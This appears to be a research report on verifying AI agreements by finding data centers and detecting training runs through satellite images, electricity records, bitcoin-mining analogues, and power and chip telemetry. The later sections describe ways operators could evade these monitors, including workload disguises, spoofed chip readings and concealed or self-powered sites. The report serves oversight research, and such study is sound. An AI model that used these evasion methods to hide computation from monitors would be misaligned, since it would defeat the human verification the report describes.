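Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for an estimate of 100 MW means between about 71 and 140 MW. Product specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two in either direction, but Epoch has not seen any that large with the right type of equipment. In two cases where it learned the real cooling capacity, its model was almost exactly right, and elsewhere the model's results were between 77% and 118% of a reference value. These comparisons somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch had adjusted it to fit the reference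 data. A stricter test would use sites that were not used to build the model.

Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts first took the equipment for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were actually air-cooled condensers. The model does not cover Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside. Such a building can still hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

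Other evidence can narrow the range. Epoch AI compared six power estimates for each building at Stargate Abilene, based on company statements, equipment and chip numbers. The estimates ran from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. Permits are also useful. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so American builders normally need a permit that lists how many they will install. But plans change, and many governments do not publish such permits.

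Some sites also use part of their power capacity for work other than AI. *Data Centers 2026*, by datacenterrichness, reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Google's sites around Columbus, Ohio, have more than one gigawatt of capacity, of which only about 500 MW is for AI.

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power, because they do not readily show power consumption or the number and type of chips. The cooling method partly solves this problem by giving a usable estimate of how much power a site can draw. Analysts still need sales data or disclosures to identify the type of chip.

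### How much of the world's computing analysts have found

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced a database of 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the AI computing capacity that chip makers had delivered worldwide. By September 2026, the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of delivered capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The November estimate is 45%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. The latest list has 99 sites with a total of 15.7 gigawatts of IT power.

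Even at the top of that interval, more than a fifth of the world's AI computing is outside the database. Most of it may be at sites that analysts could see but have not yet catalogued. Epoch AI gives priority to large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and it warns that many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. The coverage figure therefore depends on how much work analysts have done as well as on how visible the sites are. Analysts also use news reports and permits to guide their search, so the figure does not measure what satellites could find alone.

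Coverage is weakest in China. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart based on the same data, notes that only three of the 86 sites were Chinese and attributes this to the limits of open sources rather than to where companies are building. For an observer checking an international agreement, those limits matter more than the omission of a small American data center.

Finding a data center also doesn't show who is using it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google as the owner of the Omaha chips, but lists Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, only as a "speculative" user.

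### Checking announcements at Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists tested how well companies' statements about their own sites could be checked against images. The study's author had also contributed to the Epoch AI database, so the study and the database are not fully independent.

In October 2024 Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that work had begun on a site in Ajman with 20 halls of 5 MW each. A satellite image from the day before supported the claim, showing the outline of the site and disturbed ground. On 21 April 2025 the company said that the "steel structures" were complete. But an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the metal framing was still only nearing completion in late August. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

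The schedule is less open to misunderstanding. Khazna first said the data center would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but the steelwork was still incomplete in August and the roof was still taking shape in November. The company had already given a later date in April, when it said an "initial project phase" would finish in December 2026. Anyone who relied on the first announcement would have expected a working data center more than a year too early.

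The study examined xAI's first Colossus site, in Memphis. The local utility had published the position and capacity of two substations, one of 8 MW and one of 150 MW. Images showed a third about the size of the larger one, which suggested a total of roughly 300 MW, the same as in the utility's plans. The cooling method was less precise here, giving estimates from about 200 to 500 MW.

Images also showed that xAI had more gas turbines than its permits allowed. The company had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35 by April 2025. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12, within a new limit of 15. The Federation of American Scientists believes that satellites could also have detected the original violation. But the photographs that revealed it were taken from an airplane, which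 a foreign government could have kept out of its airspace.

The discrepancy was larger at Colossus 2, another xAI data center in Memphis. In January 2026, xAI's head, Elon Musk, announced that the site had reached one gigawatt. Satellite images suggested that it had only 350 MW of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

In all of these cases, the analysts knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images much better for following construction at a known site than for finding an unknown one. It warns that even very large data centers may look too generic for an analyst to recognize without knowing their location.

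### Whether a building is running

A finished data center may stand idle while its owner waits for chips or electricity. Thermal cameras could help show whether it is running, because they record the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off. SatVu sells thermal satellite images, and its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that images with 3.5-meter pixels show when a data center starts up, often days or weeks before any public announcement. It says the images can also show which cooling units and parts of a substation are in use.

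This is SatVu's marketing to investors, and it contains no error rates. SatVu published it eleven weeks before launching HotSat-2, which the Federation of American Scientists credits with a resolution of 3.5 meters. The Federation thinks useful heat signatures would probably be visible at that resolution, but it lists the question for future research. SatVu also promises monitoring "regardless of weather", although thick cloud blocks thermal infrared as well as visible light.

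The company's example is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Its computers turn electricity into heat much as AI chips do. A thermal image can therefore show that the site is running but not what it is computing, and distinguishing training from other AI work is even harder.

Ordinary photographs sometimes reveal activity too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of operations at the Chinese site partly from its cooling fans. Satellite cameras record different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves colored traces. Analysts saw these traces at the first building in June 2025 and water vapor above some of its towers in March 2026. Parked cars supported the conclusion that another building was operating too. The Federation had thought that vehicles might be the only sign of activity at a finished site, which now looks too pessimistic for sites with large outdoor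 fans.

Where the host allows flights, drones can carry thermal cameras much closer than satellites can, and Epoch AI sometimes uses their images to learn when a data center has started up. But a spinning fan or a warm roof is weak evidence of how hard the chips are working. Epoch AI estimates that its listed sites use, on average, 60% to 80% of their power capacity, so even a building that is clearly running may be drawing far less power than its cooling could handle.

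### How small a site satellites can find

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit for satellite detection at 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, because cooling equipment looks less distinctive at smaller sites. Large water-cooled plants with cooling towers are economic only above 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW data center fits into about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building is unusual.

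Data centers with 1,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 1 MW, tend to use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A data center with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Sharper satellite images would not help much at that size, because other buildings have the same equipment.

The experimental evidence for the limit comes from one classifier, which AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built to pick out data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data center above 10 MW in its sample. It missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

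Four sites are too few to establish a threshold. A program that could find half of all small data centers would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true threshold could be well below 10 MW. Finding all 20 sites above the threshold does not show that the program would find every site that large, because a program that finds 90% of them would still have a 12% chance of finding all 20.

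Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW limit depends on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They give no false-alarm rate, which would matter greatly in a search of a whole country, and they assume that nobody is hiding the site. The limit is therefore much less firmly established than the thresholds for seismic networks, which have a stated probability of detection.

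It is also high enough that substantial training runs could go undetected. Under the assumptions used earlier, 10,000 H100 chips could complete about 3×10^25 FLOP in 90 days, three times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. They could do up to twice as much with 8-bit numbers, a shorter format that Epoch AI believes most frontier developers now use. A run the size of Grok 4's would need far more than 10 MW to finish in a few months, so satellites should easily find a single site capable of it if nobody hides it.

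### Can a large site stay hidden?

When it launched its database, Epoch AI argued that the massive chillers at large data centers are hard to hide. Physics supports this, since a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents gives off roughly 100 MW of heat around the clock, and that heat has to go into the air or water. A site with its chips underground would still have to release this heat, even though the building would be hidden.

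Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are less confident. They consider violations by states with plenty of money and expertise. They recommend tracking chips through the supply chain "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers", partly because covert sites may be hard to find and developers may learn to train one model across many smaller sites.

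An underground data center would hide much of what satellites normally look for. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that seismic sensors could pick up vibrations from its fans and compressors, but the sensors would have to be close to the site, and damping might make the vibrations too weak to detect. Such sensors could help confirm a suspicion about a particular site, but they could not monitor a whole country from a distance like the stations that record nuclear tests. Construction might still reveal the site to satellites, since workers would have to remove large amounts of rock, as they would for a nuclear test cavity.

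A data center inside another industrial site can be hard to identify because factories may have their own substations and cooling towers. The Federation of American Scientists notes that analysts already struggle to tell which equipment belongs to which building. Cooling towers beside a small building make a 10 MW site stand out, but this clue is much less useful where large buildings are common. If the utility cooperates, its records might still show unusual power use at such a site.

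Amazon's standard buildings are the best evidence against relying too heavily on chillers to spot AI data centers. They can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling equipment outside, even though nobody designed them to deceive satellites. Analysts found the ones in Mississippi because they had a report naming the county and knew what Amazon's buildings looked like. They would have neither advantage if a state built in an unfamiliar style and kept the project out of the news. However, Epoch AI expects Amazon's design to become less practical as data centers pack more power into the same space.

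A conventional site of several hundred megawatts would probably be very hard to hide from a government looking for it. There is much less evidence about sites between 10 and 100 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten say that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, though they think the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They also say active concealment has not been studied enough. The Sterling and Azgir explosions provided measurements of how well a cavity hides a nuclear test, but the published evidence on data centers comes almost entirely from sites whose owners were not trying to hide them.

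A government could afford to search unfamiliar territory. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of commercial satellite images at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, one pass over an area the size of France would cost about $8 million. Free Sentinel-2 images could narrow the search to places with recent construction, but that would miss an evader who used an existing building.

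### How much warning construction gives

A large data center is visible long before it can train a model. Among the sites Epoch AI tracked in 2025, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. At Horinger, builders began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building was running 20 months later. Another building there was under construction in August 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to open in February 2028. The forecasts with the shortest lead times come once the cooling equipment is in place. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* reports finished chillers on a building in northern China that lacked only its roof, and predicts that the building will be operating by the end of 2026.

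Such forecasts are rough. Epoch AI expected Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio to pass one gigawatt of total power in May 2026. The latest list puts it at 676 MW of IT power, or about 810 MW in total with the overhead usually assumed for such a company. Either construction fell behind or analysts revised their estimate of the site's capacity. The earliest signs can also be hard to interpret. Fenced yards and storage units stood on the Ajman site five months before Khazna's announcement, but no one could have told from the image that they were the start of a data center.

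Preparations for a nuclear test may be visible too, but they don't reveal whether or when the explosion will take place. Seismic stations usually provide the first firm evidence, within minutes of the explosion. By then the tester has collected the data it wanted. With a new data center, other governments may have a year or more to ask questions or object before any training begins.

However, that warning applies to the building, not to each training run inside it. An owner who moves chips into an existing building may give little warning of even the first run. A monitor could then miss much of a run between two images. At Horinger, one building did not appear to be fully operational on 5 March 2026 but was running by 12 May, 68 days later. That gap is about three-quarters of the length of a 90-day run.

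More frequent images would narrow the gap. The Federation of American Scientists says a recent high-resolution image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $3,000 each, weekly images of all 99 sites on the current list would cost about $15 million a year, though clouds would spoil some of the images.

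## Does electricity use reveal an undeclared site?

An electricity meter runs continuously, while satellite images leave gaps. The utility that reads the meter would see a large computing site as a steady load, nearly the same at night as during the day. Few other customers use power this way at 100 MW, but many factories and campuses do at 10 MW, and at 1 MW hospitals and supermarkets do too. A foreign government usually cannot read the meter, and a site that generates its own power may not have one.

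### What a meter shows, and to whom

Most commercial buildings draw far more power during working hours than at night. Koopmanschap and Barten list the exceptions: data centers, cryptocurrency mines (where computers earn digital currency), telephone exchanges, buildings with a lot of refrigeration, and factories that run continuously.

Even a monthly bill can be enough to distinguish a data center from an office complex. Utilities calculate a customer's load factor by dividing the energy it used by what it would have used at its highest draw around the clock. A data center that draws 10 MW throughout a 30-day month uses 7.2 GWh and has a load factor of 100%. An office complex that draws 10 MW for ten hours on each of 22 working days, and almost nothing otherwise, uses 2.2 GWh and has a load factor of 31%. Billing records don't capture the second-by-second changes in power draw that might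 help show what kind of computing is under way.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest estimating a site's computing from its energy use, but accept that this may catch only large violations. The power needed per chip differs so much between Abilene and Horinger that a steady 10 MW could supply anywhere from about 5,000 to 17,000 H100-equivalents.

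The utility has the electricity records, and its government can normally demand them. A foreign service would have to steal them or place its own measuring devices on the grid, which is why Wasil and colleagues count energy monitoring among the methods that need no consent. It is safer to assume that the utility's cooperation will be needed, though, because a state that hides a data center can also withhold or alter its utility's records.

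National electricity totals are easier to obtain but too coarse to reveal a single data center. Wasil and colleagues point out that economists have compared China's energy use with its reported growth to argue that the growth figures were exaggerated. That method works for an entire economy, but one data center uses too small a share of the total. In Russia, cryptocurrency mining has an installed capacity of 2.3 to 2.7 gigawatts and accounts for about 1.5% of national electricity consumption, according to an industry association quoted in Kommersant's *Крипта стоит на месте*. At that ratio, a 10 MW data center would account for less than 0.01% of consumption. To detect one, an observer needs records for individual customers, or at least for individual substations.

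### What else draws as much

The table uses the earlier assumptions of 1 kW per H100 chip, before cooling, and a run of 90 days.

| Steady load | H100 chips | Training in 90 days | Other customers with similar loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 100,000 | 3×10^26 FLOP | Aluminum smelters, desalination plants, large cryptocurrency mines |
| 10 MW | 10,000 | 3×10^25 FLOP | Chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital and university campuses |
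| 1 MW | 1,000 | 3×10^24 FLOP | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges |

Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match for large AI sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The mines average 75 MW each, and some reach 500 MW. The AI data centers on Epoch AI's list range from under 50 MW to over 1,000 MW, so in the United States the two overlap across most of that range.

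The usual estimate, made by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim in 2023, is that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW (a 70% confidence interval). They thought this was probably an undercount because they were missing Chinese sites and many that companies run for their own use. The estimate is also out of date. The sites on Epoch AI's newer list, many of them built since then, have close to 20 gigawatts of capacity including cooling, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. But that list can't replace the 2023 count because it covers fewer than a hundred sites, all of them for AI.

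Most of the data centers in the 2023 estimate are not undeclared AI training sites either. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 finding that more than 80% of data center electricity goes to work other than AI.

The number of data centers rises quickly as the threshold drops below 10 MW. Pilz and Heim estimated that there are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The number above 1 MW must lie between that estimate and their estimate for larger sites, so it could be anywhere from a few hundred to 30,000. Koopmanschap and Barten start this range at 1,325, but that is the top of the estimate for the larger sites, and the true number could be lower. A 0.1 MW data center uses about as much electricity as an ordinary mid-sized business, and the United States alone has millions of those.

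These numbers matter because inspectors may have to visit each site whose electricity use cannot be explained from records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes inspecting any site with unusually high power use, which could include checking every aluminum smelter to make sure none has been turned into a data center. With consent, inspectors could visit a few hundred large sites, but not tens of thousands of supermarkets and hotels. The same proposal would require monitoring of any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Such a cluster draws about as much power as 15 American homes, so finding one would depend on sales records, mandatory reporting and informants.

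### Lines, substations and turbines

An observer without the records can still look at the equipment that delivers the power. Scher and colleagues argue that a site with hundreds of thousands of chips draws as much power as a small city and needs large transmission lines. Public satellite images already show the lines to smelters and desalination plants with similar demands. Burying the line would take a long time, and satellites could see the digging. Scher and colleagues think it unlikely that any large data center gets its power through buried lines today, but they base this on the cost and effort involved and don't report searching for such a site.

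Power lines and substations show how much power a site could draw, but not how much it is drawing or what for. At Colossus in Memphis, the substations indicated a capacity of about 300 MW. An old smelter already has a power line and substation, so a data center inside one would need no new connection that would show up in satellite images. This is probably why Scher and colleagues single out smelters for inspection.

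Electricity use is much weaker evidence for small sites. Scher and Thiergart consider a developer who trains one model across many sites with 5,000 H100 chips each. They calculate that each site would need about 6 MW, roughly the consumption of 5,500 American homes, and they think this is too little to reveal a secret data center. They are probably right about detection from outside the country, since connections large enough to serve a small town are common. The utility would know that it had a 6 MW customer, but it would have many others of the same size.

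A site can also generate its own electricity, which Koopmanschap and Barten regard as a fairly simple way to defeat power monitoring at any scale. They add that policies encouraging data centers to bring their own generation may make this normal. Kommersant reports that industrial cryptocurrency miners in Russia already often switch to gas generation, because grid power there costs more than 5 rubles per kilowatt-hour, while miners worldwide pay the equivalent of about 2.5 to 3.

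But "at any scale" seems too strong. Generating power on site removes the utility's record but adds equipment that someone can photograph. Aerial photographs revealed xAI's extra gas turbines in Memphis. Turbines for 100 MW also need a large, constant supply of fuel. The claim is more convincing at 1 MW, because many hospitals and ordinary data centers keep emergency generators of that size.

An existing power source would be harder to spot than new turbines. Wasil and colleagues note that energy monitoring could miss a data center inside a power plant, since its electricity need not pass through a customer's meter. Scher and Thiergart mention naval reactors, of which the United States has at least 100, each able to supply tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. They conclude that a state could secretly arrange hundreds of megawatts for training, though not easily. Few states have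 such reactors, and no one has reported an attempt to use either source this way.

### What illegal bitcoin mines show

Covert cryptocurrency mining is the closest thing to a real record of hidden computing. Bitcoin miners run specialized machines day and night in a guessing competition that pays in coins. Electricity is their main cost, and several governments have tried to stop mining.

China had 75.5% of the world's bitcoin mining power in September 2019 and 46% in April 2021, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus*. The government banned mining in June 2021. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) put China's share at zero in July and August, then at 22.3% in September and 21.1% the following January. Mining was growing worldwide, so January's slightly smaller share represented about 30% more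 computing than September's. The Centre attributed the survival of Chinese mining partly to off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites.

The Centre doubted that the sudden recovery was real, since miners could hardly have found or built that many hidden sites in a month. Its data come from mining pools, through which miners combine their computing and share the rewards. The pools record where each connection appears to come from, and a miner can disguise this by routing the connection through another country. The same data put Germany's share of the world's mining at 3.1% and Ireland's at 2%, although the Centre knew of no significant mining in either. Many Chinese miners probably never stopped and hid their location for two months. If so, the best public measure fell to zero while much of the banned activity continued. The reported share for Iran, another country with many illegal mines,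 fell from 3.1% to 0.1% between August 2021 and January 2022, and may be just as misleading.

Newer estimates still put a lot of mining in China. Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Hash Still Concentrated As Top 3 Nations Control 65%* reports a 2026 share of 12% from the data provider Hashrate Index, and a Russian mining company told Kommersant that the share was about 14% at the end of 2025. If Chinese machines are as efficient as Russian ones, a 14% share would draw a little over 2 gigawatts. But the location data remain poor. Hashrate Index puts 29% of mining in Russia and China together, while a Cambridge survey cited in The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025) puts more than 75% in the United States, which would leave less than 25% for all other countries combined. None of these figures shows how much of China's mining local officials know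 about and tolerate.

In Malaysia, the police and the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, find hidden cryptocurrency mines by looking for stolen electricity, since mining is legal for anyone who pays for the power and the taxes. Thieves usually connect their machines ahead of the customer's meter. In a pilot program described on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, the utility measures the power entering a neighborhood and compares it with the total on the customers' meters. It uses any shortfall to identify particular streets, which teams then search with thermal drones and handheld sensors. MEXC's account is a weak source, but The Star also describes the drones and sensors.

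Some discoveries depended on luck. Neighbors complained about odd birdsong, which turned out to be recordings that miners played to cover the noise of their machines. Miners occupied a largely empty shopping mall from early 2022 and left by early 2025, after a TikTok video of their operation spread widely.

The utility detected 13,827 sites between 2020 and August 2025, according to DW. Most were tiny. *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, reports that police seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, or about 25 per raid. A typical machine draws roughly 3 kW, so 25 draw about 75 kW, which is less than a single current AI rack.

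Despite these raids, illegal mining still cost the utility RM700 million a year, a deputy minister said in May 2026, according to Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026). In Malay Mail's *Johor police arrest three, seize 71 Bitcoin mining machines* (2026), 71 machines in three houses and a shop-house cost the utility about RM67,500 in a month. If that case is typical, RM700 million a year corresponds to roughly 61,000 machines drawing about 180 MW. This would be slightly more than the server power of the largest training run in the earlier table, spread across small sites that are still running after years of searching by the country's own police and utility.

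### How far the comparison with mining goes

The Malaysian record is evidence that nobody can reliably find small steady loads from electricity data alone, even with every meter available. It is weaker evidence about large loads. A mining machine works by itself and needs only a basic internet connection, so an owner can put twenty of them in a rented house. Chips that train a model have to exchange data constantly, so they work best in large clusters or in smaller ones with very good connections between them. An AI developer who copied the miners would need thousands of houses and would lose much of the chips' computing power to slow connections.

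In other ways, a hidden AI site would be harder to find than a mine. Malaysia's authorities wanted to find the mines and controlled the meters, whereas a government that breaks an international agreement may be protecting the site. The site would also have no reason to steal electricity, and without theft the neighborhood meter would match the total from customer meters. Miners also reveal their total computing when they connect to pools, which is how Cambridge could tell that mining in China had continued, but a secret training run requires no such connection.

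A load of 100 MW or more is enough to put a site on a short list, and an observer can identify such a load from the transmission line without the utility's records. The observer still has to rule out smelters and cryptocurrency mines. At 10 MW, the list is so long that the observer needs a second source of evidence to narrow it. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend satellite images, because an ordinary-looking building may draw a suspicious amount of power and an odd-looking one may draw very little. They treat the two kinds of evidence as independent, which is reasonable for a data center in a plain warehouse. But a factory can explain both the power use and the cooling towers, so disguising a data center as a factory would defeat both methods. In that case, it would be more useful to compare the factory's electricity use with its output, since a smelter that uses its normal amount of power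 but ships less metal may be powering something else.

To find a 1 MW site, an observer would have to start from evidence other than electricity use, such as a chip sale record or an employee's report. Electricity records could then help confirm that a particular building was using far more power than its stated business needs.

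## Can an observer tell training from other computing?

Seismologists separate explosions from earthquakes by comparing the waves that each produces. An observer of a data center has a similar problem, because chips that train a model can also run inference or do work unrelated to AI, and a limit on training would leave those uses legal. The evidence that training can be identified across a whole site comes only from simulations, in which a meter on the site's power supply can pick it out within five minutes because training makes the power draw rise and fall in a regular rhythm. But somebody has to install the meter, and some permitted work has the same rhythm.

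### Why training has a beat

A large training run proceeds in short steps called iterations. In each one, every chip runs its share of the data through the model, then works backward to calculate how the parameters should change. The chips exchange these results over the network and update the parameters together, and none can start the next iteration until the slowest has finished. They draw close to full power while they compute and much less while they exchange results. Since they all do this at the same time, the whole site's power draw rises and falls with each iteration.

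The swings in power draw can be very large. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for power supplies that smooth them out, describes a 50,000-chip run that might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, model a shallower dip of about 30%, with computing taking 55% to 80% of each cycle. The depth of the dip depends partly on how much computing the chips can do while they exchange results.

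One cycle often takes about a second, but *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measured swings that repeat at intervals from one second to tens of seconds. Chips waiting for a backup copy of the model can also cause a long pause, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026).

Inference has no such shared rhythm. When a request arrives, the chips process the whole prompt in a short burst of high power use, then generate the answer piece by piece at lower power. Requests arrive at random times, and the server adds new ones to the batch and drops finished ones at every step. The time per step therefore keeps changing, and the rises and falls in power across thousands of chips mostly don't line up.

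### Following a beat that drifts

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect this rhythm in a whole facility's power draw. They had no recordings from a real site, so they used simulated ones. Each simulated site had one main job with 90% of the computing power and eight small jobs that shared the rest. The small jobs were training and fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. The main job was training at some sites and inference at others.

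One overheated chip or congested cable delays every other chip in a training run, so the length of an iteration changes over seconds or hours. A detector that looks for a single fixed frequency can therefore lose the signal. Kimpson and colleagues used a method from passive sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a frequency as it changes.

The method divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. Within each frame, it measures how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It then searches for the path through the frames, one frequency per frame, that gives the highest score:

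score = (total contrast along the path − total steps between frequencies) ÷ number of frames

Contrast is the logarithm of the variation at the chosen frequency divided by the median variation in that frame. A step is a move to the next frequency on the list. A training run produces high contrast at nearly the same frequency from frame to frame, so its path scores well. Inference also produces strong variation, but the frequency changes between frames, so a path that follows it loses points for every jump. Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold at a score of about 0.91, which only 1% of the simulated inference sites exceeded.

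At that false-alarm rate, the tracker detected every training run when the rhythm was steady or drifted moderately, and 96% of runs at the largest drift tested. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of steady runs but only 23% when the frequency typically drifted by 0.4 cycles per second. The tracker came within four percentage points of a near-ideal detector that was given the average power patterns of training and inference in advance.

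The meter can be fairly ordinary, but it has to take a reading at least twice a second and average the power over no more than half a second. If it averages over a full second, the highs and lows of a one-second cycle cancel out, and detection falls to 32%.

A site's size matters less for this method than for satellites, which have difficulty detecting sites below about 10 MW. The method depends on how strong the run's rhythm is compared with everything else behind the meter, so it could in principle work at a small site too. Runs with slow cycles are a bigger concern, because the search covers cycles lasting roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds and some measured swings are much slower. Kimpson and colleagues say a monitor could search lower frequencies by using longer frames, but their results don't cover such runs.

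### What it costs to hide the beat

An operator who knows about the meter can vary the workload to disturb the rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of doing this, at 46 settings in total. At 43 of those settings, the tracker still detected training in at least 95% of five-minute windows. Two of the other three hid at most 24% of windows and more than doubled the training time.

Only extreme variation in the workload did much better. One form hid 55% of windows and another hid 73%. Neither slowed the chips, but both made the model learn less from each unit of computing. To measure this, Kimpson and colleagues trained a small language model with and without the disguises and compared how much data it needed to reach the same loss, a measure of its prediction error. The form that hid 55% of windows needed 267% more computing, while the form that hid 73% needed only 93% more. Tuning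 the training settings to suit the second form reduced the extra computing to 81%.

On the same chips, an overhead of 81% to 93% would stretch a 90-day run to between 163 and 174 days. It is hard to say whether a large run would have the same overhead. The model in the experiment had 30 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the theory that might be used to extrapolate was not very accurate even for that model, predicting an overhead of 163% where the experiment measured 267%.

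A monitor that misses 73% of five-minute windows can still detect a training run, since a day contains 288 windows. But if it raised the alarm at every suspicious window, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. Kimpson and colleagues instead combined the windows into a running total. For each window, they calculated *p*, roughly the share of innocent windows that score at least as high, and multiplied the total by 1/(2√*p*). A *p* of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, while an unremarkable *p* of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7. The alarm goes off when the total passes 1,000, which should happen at no more than one innocent site in a thousand.

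Against the disguise that hid 73% of windows, this test caught 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Within six hours, it caught every run that used the other form of extreme variation. Three of 2,000 simulated innocent sites set off a false alarm during the day, which is consistent with the intended rate of 0.1%.

Watching for longer would not necessarily catch the other 13%. In 25 of the 200 disguised runs, the evidence did not build up on average, so this test would probably never flag them. Whether a run escapes detection depends largely on its underlying rhythm, which an operator can partly control. An operator who knew the detector well might therefore escape detection more often than the average of one run in eight.

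### Measuring individual chips

A facility meter adds up the power draw of thousands of chips, which hides a lot of detail. Researchers have also tried to identify training from single chips or small groups in experiments on real hardware.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine chip models, from laptop chips to recent data-center ones. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy across all runs, including disguised ones.

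That figure comes from a collection in which more than 60% of the runs were training. At a site that runs only inference, the false-positive rate matters more. It was about 3% for each 30-second window, which would produce nearly 90 false flags per chip per day if the same rate held at such a site. A monitor would have to combine many readings before acting, as the facility-level test does.

Rahman and Tajdari also ran five rounds of a contest between disguises and detectors. When they tested the classifier on a type of disguise it had not seen before, it identified the workload correctly 95.2% of the time on average. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% against the hardest disguises, which they designed knowing how an earlier version of the classifier worked. Once the classifier had learned from examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time, so a monitor's success depends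 heavily on anticipating what the operator will try. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of training spread over several chips, which was easier to recognize because the traffic between chips provides further clues. This is encouraging for large runs, although the biggest group in the experiments had eight chips.

The operator controls the chips that report the readings, so it could send false values. Rahman and Tajdari assume that tamper-resistant hardware will prevent this, but they leave building it to others.

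In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided the problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single H200, a successor to the H100. The probe measured the current ten million times a second for five seconds. Using 930 of these recordings, a classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's parameters, a step that inference doesn't have. Power dips because memory speed limits this step more than computing speed does.

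Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises, which reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. The classifier caught three of them at least 99% of the time without having seen them before. It caught the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98% of the time after the researchers added a rule to detect the characteristic dip. But they wrote that rule for this disguise, so its success is weaker evidence that the classifier would catch a new one.

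A monitor could also learn to recognize permitted work and flag anything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one H200. He recorded the current while the chip ran inference or sat idle, then set an alarm for readings that looked different. The alarm caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and went off once during 8.8 hours of permitted activity. However, the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time, so the false-alarm rate during inference could be as high as six an hour.

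The method also depends on a trustworthy recording of the permitted work. If that recording is incomplete or contains training, the monitor can miss every hidden episode of training without any sign of a fault. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording and then test the monitor on work they know is training. They would need recordings from several days, because a monitor that relied on a short recording from one day flagged 29% of ordinary inference on other days.

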